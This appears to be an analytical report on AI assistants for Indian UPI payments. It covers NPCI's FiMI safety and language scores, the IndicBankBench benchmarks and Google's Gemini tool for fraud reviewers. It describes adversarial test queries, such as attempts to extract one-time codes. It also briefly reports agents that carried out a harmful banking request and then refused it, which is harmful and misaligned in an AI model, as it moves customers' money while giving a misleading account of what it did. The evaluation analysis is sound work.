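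Most of the remaining gap comes from restarting mandates, where the difference could easily be due to chance. A model would get the Hindi score of 51.43% with just 9 correct calls and 17 errors, so this part of the test may have been very small. FiMI is weaker at pausing mandates, scoring only about 40% in either language, so many users who want to stop a payment temporarily may not get the help they need.

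The Hindi questions were translations of the English ones, and NPCI publishes no separate scores for Hinglish. The results therefore don't measure how well FiMI handles the messages that NPCI found to be most common.

### FiMI's safety scores

NPCI compared FiMI with an earlier prototype of the assistant, which relied on a general-purpose model and long written instructions.

| Condition | Prototype's model | FiMI |
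|---|---|---|
| Unsafe queries blocked without written instructions | 0% | 39% |
| Safety score with written instructions | About 74% at best | About 90% |

FiMI blocked 39% of unsafe queries with training alone and 90% with minimal instructions. Users of UPI Help would not experience the lower rate, because a working assistant normally has instructions, but it matters to any bank that might reuse the model with different ones.

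The 90% score is harder to interpret. A judge model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, rated replies from 1 to 5, and NPCI does not explain how it turned these ratings into a percentage. The score could mean that the average rating was 4.5, which is 90% of the maximum, or that nine in ten replies received a 5 and the rest were counted as zero.

NPCI also uses a broad definition of safety. FiMI is supposed to stay neutral between payment apps, so a request to name the best UPI app counts as an adversarial example. In other tests, the user tries to extract one-time codes or get the assistant to promise an immediate refund. None of the published examples is a request for help writing a scam message. The score mostly measures whether FiMI follows customer service rules, so it is not comparable with the refusal rates in studies of harmful requests.

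The prototype may not have used the Mistral model in the previous table. Its model scored 3.27% for pausing a mandate, whereas Mistral scored 15.4% in English and 4.1% in Hindi. Either the model or the test was different, and that difference could account for some of the improvement in safety.

A single score for all languages can hide a large gap. If nine-tenths of the test conversations were in English and the rest in Hinglish, a model could score 95% in English and 45% in Hinglish and still average 90%. If 62% were in Hinglish, as in the social media analysis, a model could reach the same average with 99% in the other forms and about 85% in Hinglish. NPCI does not publish the mix of languages in its safety test, so readers cannot rule out either possibility.

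FiMI's results allowed NPCI to drop a separate model that had checked each query for safety. The checker needed about 5,000 tokens per query, so removing it makes the assistant faster and cheaper, but also removes a second chance to catch mistakes.

The training experiments are another reason to test safety after every change. When NPCI trained the model only on UPI conversations, the model's score on a general instruction-following test fell from 79% to about 12%. Adding financial questions and 25,000 general instruction examples brought the score back up to 74%. Refusals also come from general instruction training, so narrow training could weaken them too. NPCI publishes no safety scores for the different training mixtures.

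### Recognising a victim

For a payment assistant, noticing that a user is being defrauded may matter more than refusing to help a criminal. Suppose a user asks in Hinglish why a refund is "pending" and mentions that the buyer wants them to enter their PIN. A good assistant would recognise the scam and tell the user not to enter the PIN, while one that responds only to the word "pending" would look up the transaction.

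NPCI's scoring could discourage replies that respond to signs of a scam. One of its five measures, relevance, rewards the model for filtering out irrelevant details and steering the conversation towards a banking solution. In a scam, a detail that looks irrelevant, such as a second caller waiting on the line, may be the clearest warning sign. The measures for factual accuracy and domain knowledge could offset this effect if the test includes enough conversations with scam victims, but NPCI does not report results for those conversations separately.

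### FiMI Banking and its public tests

In September 2026, NPCI introduced FiMI Banking, a model for retail banks. Retail Banker International reports that NPCI built it from Google's Gemma and trained it on Indian banking scenarios. NPCI will develop it further with HDFC Bank, a large private bank. The model is meant to answer questions and carry out tasks within a bank's systems, so an unsafe decision could move money.

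NPCI released two benchmarks with the model, both of which use artificial customers and accounts. IndicBankBench has 799 scripted conversations in six areas of retail banking and measures safety, actions and whether replies are appropriate. Scoring safety and actions separately helps distinguish a safe agent from one that cannot use its tools.

The other benchmark has 1,000 tasks in which a second model plays the customer. *Navital Gym* (2026), a separate set of tests for agents in India, describes how this benchmark works. The agent can use a bank database with 944 invented customers and 24 reference documents. The score depends on the tool actions that the task requires and on the final state of the database. This scoring would catch agents that carry out a harmful request and then refuse it, as some did in the joint exercise.

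To compare languages with a scripted conversation, researchers can translate the customer's messages and keep everything else the same. A simulated customer is more realistic because it responds to what the agent does, but it may write clearer Hindi than Hinglish or reveal more information in English. A difference between languages could then come from the customer model rather than the banking agent.

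The licence for IndicBankBench allows anyone to use and adapt its 799 conversations, so outsiders could produce matching versions in Hinglish and regional languages and publish a safety score for each. They would need native speakers to check that each translated request poses the same risk, especially when the risk depends on one word, such as "pause" or "cancel".

### Google Pay's assistant for fraud reviewers

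In 2024, Dahiphale and colleagues at Google described using Gemini in Google Pay, where it was meant to help the people who review suspicious UPI payments. The app's existing models automatically blocked payments that they identified as scams with high confidence, and less certain cases went to these reviewers.

The process had four main steps:

1. The team selected about 20 pieces of information about each payment, including the amount, any written note, the payer's and recipient's histories, and spam reports.
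2. They converted numbers into descriptions such as "low" or "very high", which the model could interpret more easily.
3. They gave Gemini background on UPI scams, a list of warning signs and two worked examples.
4. Gemini listed the reasons to suspect fraud and the reasons to think the payment was legitimate, then gave a verdict and the likely type of scam.

The order of the warning signs affected the results, and Gemini did best when the most important ones came first.

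Gemini Ultra classified 93.33% of a selected set of payments correctly, and 89% of its explanations were accurate. The team also reports that 32% of its accurate reasons were missing from the reviewers' notes. These results appear to come from only about 40 payments. The accuracy figure fits 28 correct out of 30 or 42 out of 45, and with 30 payments the true rate could be from about 78% to 99%.

The team balanced scams and legitimate payments in its data, which also makes the task look easier than it would be in practice. If only 10% of the payments sent for review were scams, and Gemini were 93.33% accurate on both kinds, about 61% of its fraud verdicts would be correct. Those verdicts could still help a reviewer who checks the reasons, but they would be a poor basis for blocking payments automatically.

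The researchers had much more data for the simpler task of classifying payments, with up to 4 million training transactions. Gemini Nano, a version small enough to run on a phone, performed nearly as well as the larger models. Google has since replaced the early Gemini versions used in these experiments, so the results are better evidence that the method can work than of how well Google Pay detects scams now.

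### Detecting patterns and understanding words

Google Pay's reviewer tool depends less on language than a chat assistant does, because most of its information comes from amounts, histories and reports. The model could misinterpret a note in Hinglish, but it would still have the other evidence. The table shows how much different kinds of scam warning depend on understanding the victim's language.

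| What the system checks | Possible warning sign | Effect of a change in language |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and payments | A new account suddenly receives many large transfers | Almost none |
| Phone numbers | Many people have reported the caller | Almost none |
| Links | A web address imitates a bank's | Small |
| Text messages | The sender threatens to block an account | The system has to understand the language and script |
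| Speech during a call | A supposed police officer demands a transfer | The system has to transcribe the speech and understand it |

Even systems that check only accounts or phone numbers must show warnings the user can understand. Systems that analyse the conversation can catch scams where the phone number is new and the payment looks normal, but they must handle mixed languages, regional accents and inconsistent spelling.

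A list of supported languages can be misleading because it may refer to only one part of a system. An app could show warnings in Hindi but detect scams only in English messages, or it could detect a scam but show the warning in a script the user cannot read. A useful test has to check both whether the system detects the scam and whether the user understands the warning.

Indian authorities continue to invest in systems that look for patterns. Rao (2026) reports in *RBI Speeds Up IDPIC Rollout To Combat Digital Payment Frauds* that the RBI is speeding up the rollout of a platform that shares fraud information in real time, and that eight banks were testing it in September 2026.

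Payment services may come to depend more on spoken language. In *India's payments chief says AI will drive UPI*, Stan (2026) reports that NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, expects AI to help UPI grow by improving fraud detection and letting people sign up by voice in several languages. Voice sign-up could bring in people who find it hard to read or type, and written warnings would be of limited use to them. *Navital Gym* describes VoiceAgentBench, a benchmark that tests the abilities and safety of voice agents in English and six Indian languages. A voice assistant for payments would need similar tests with code-mixed speech, including calls in which the user is already following a scammer's instructions.
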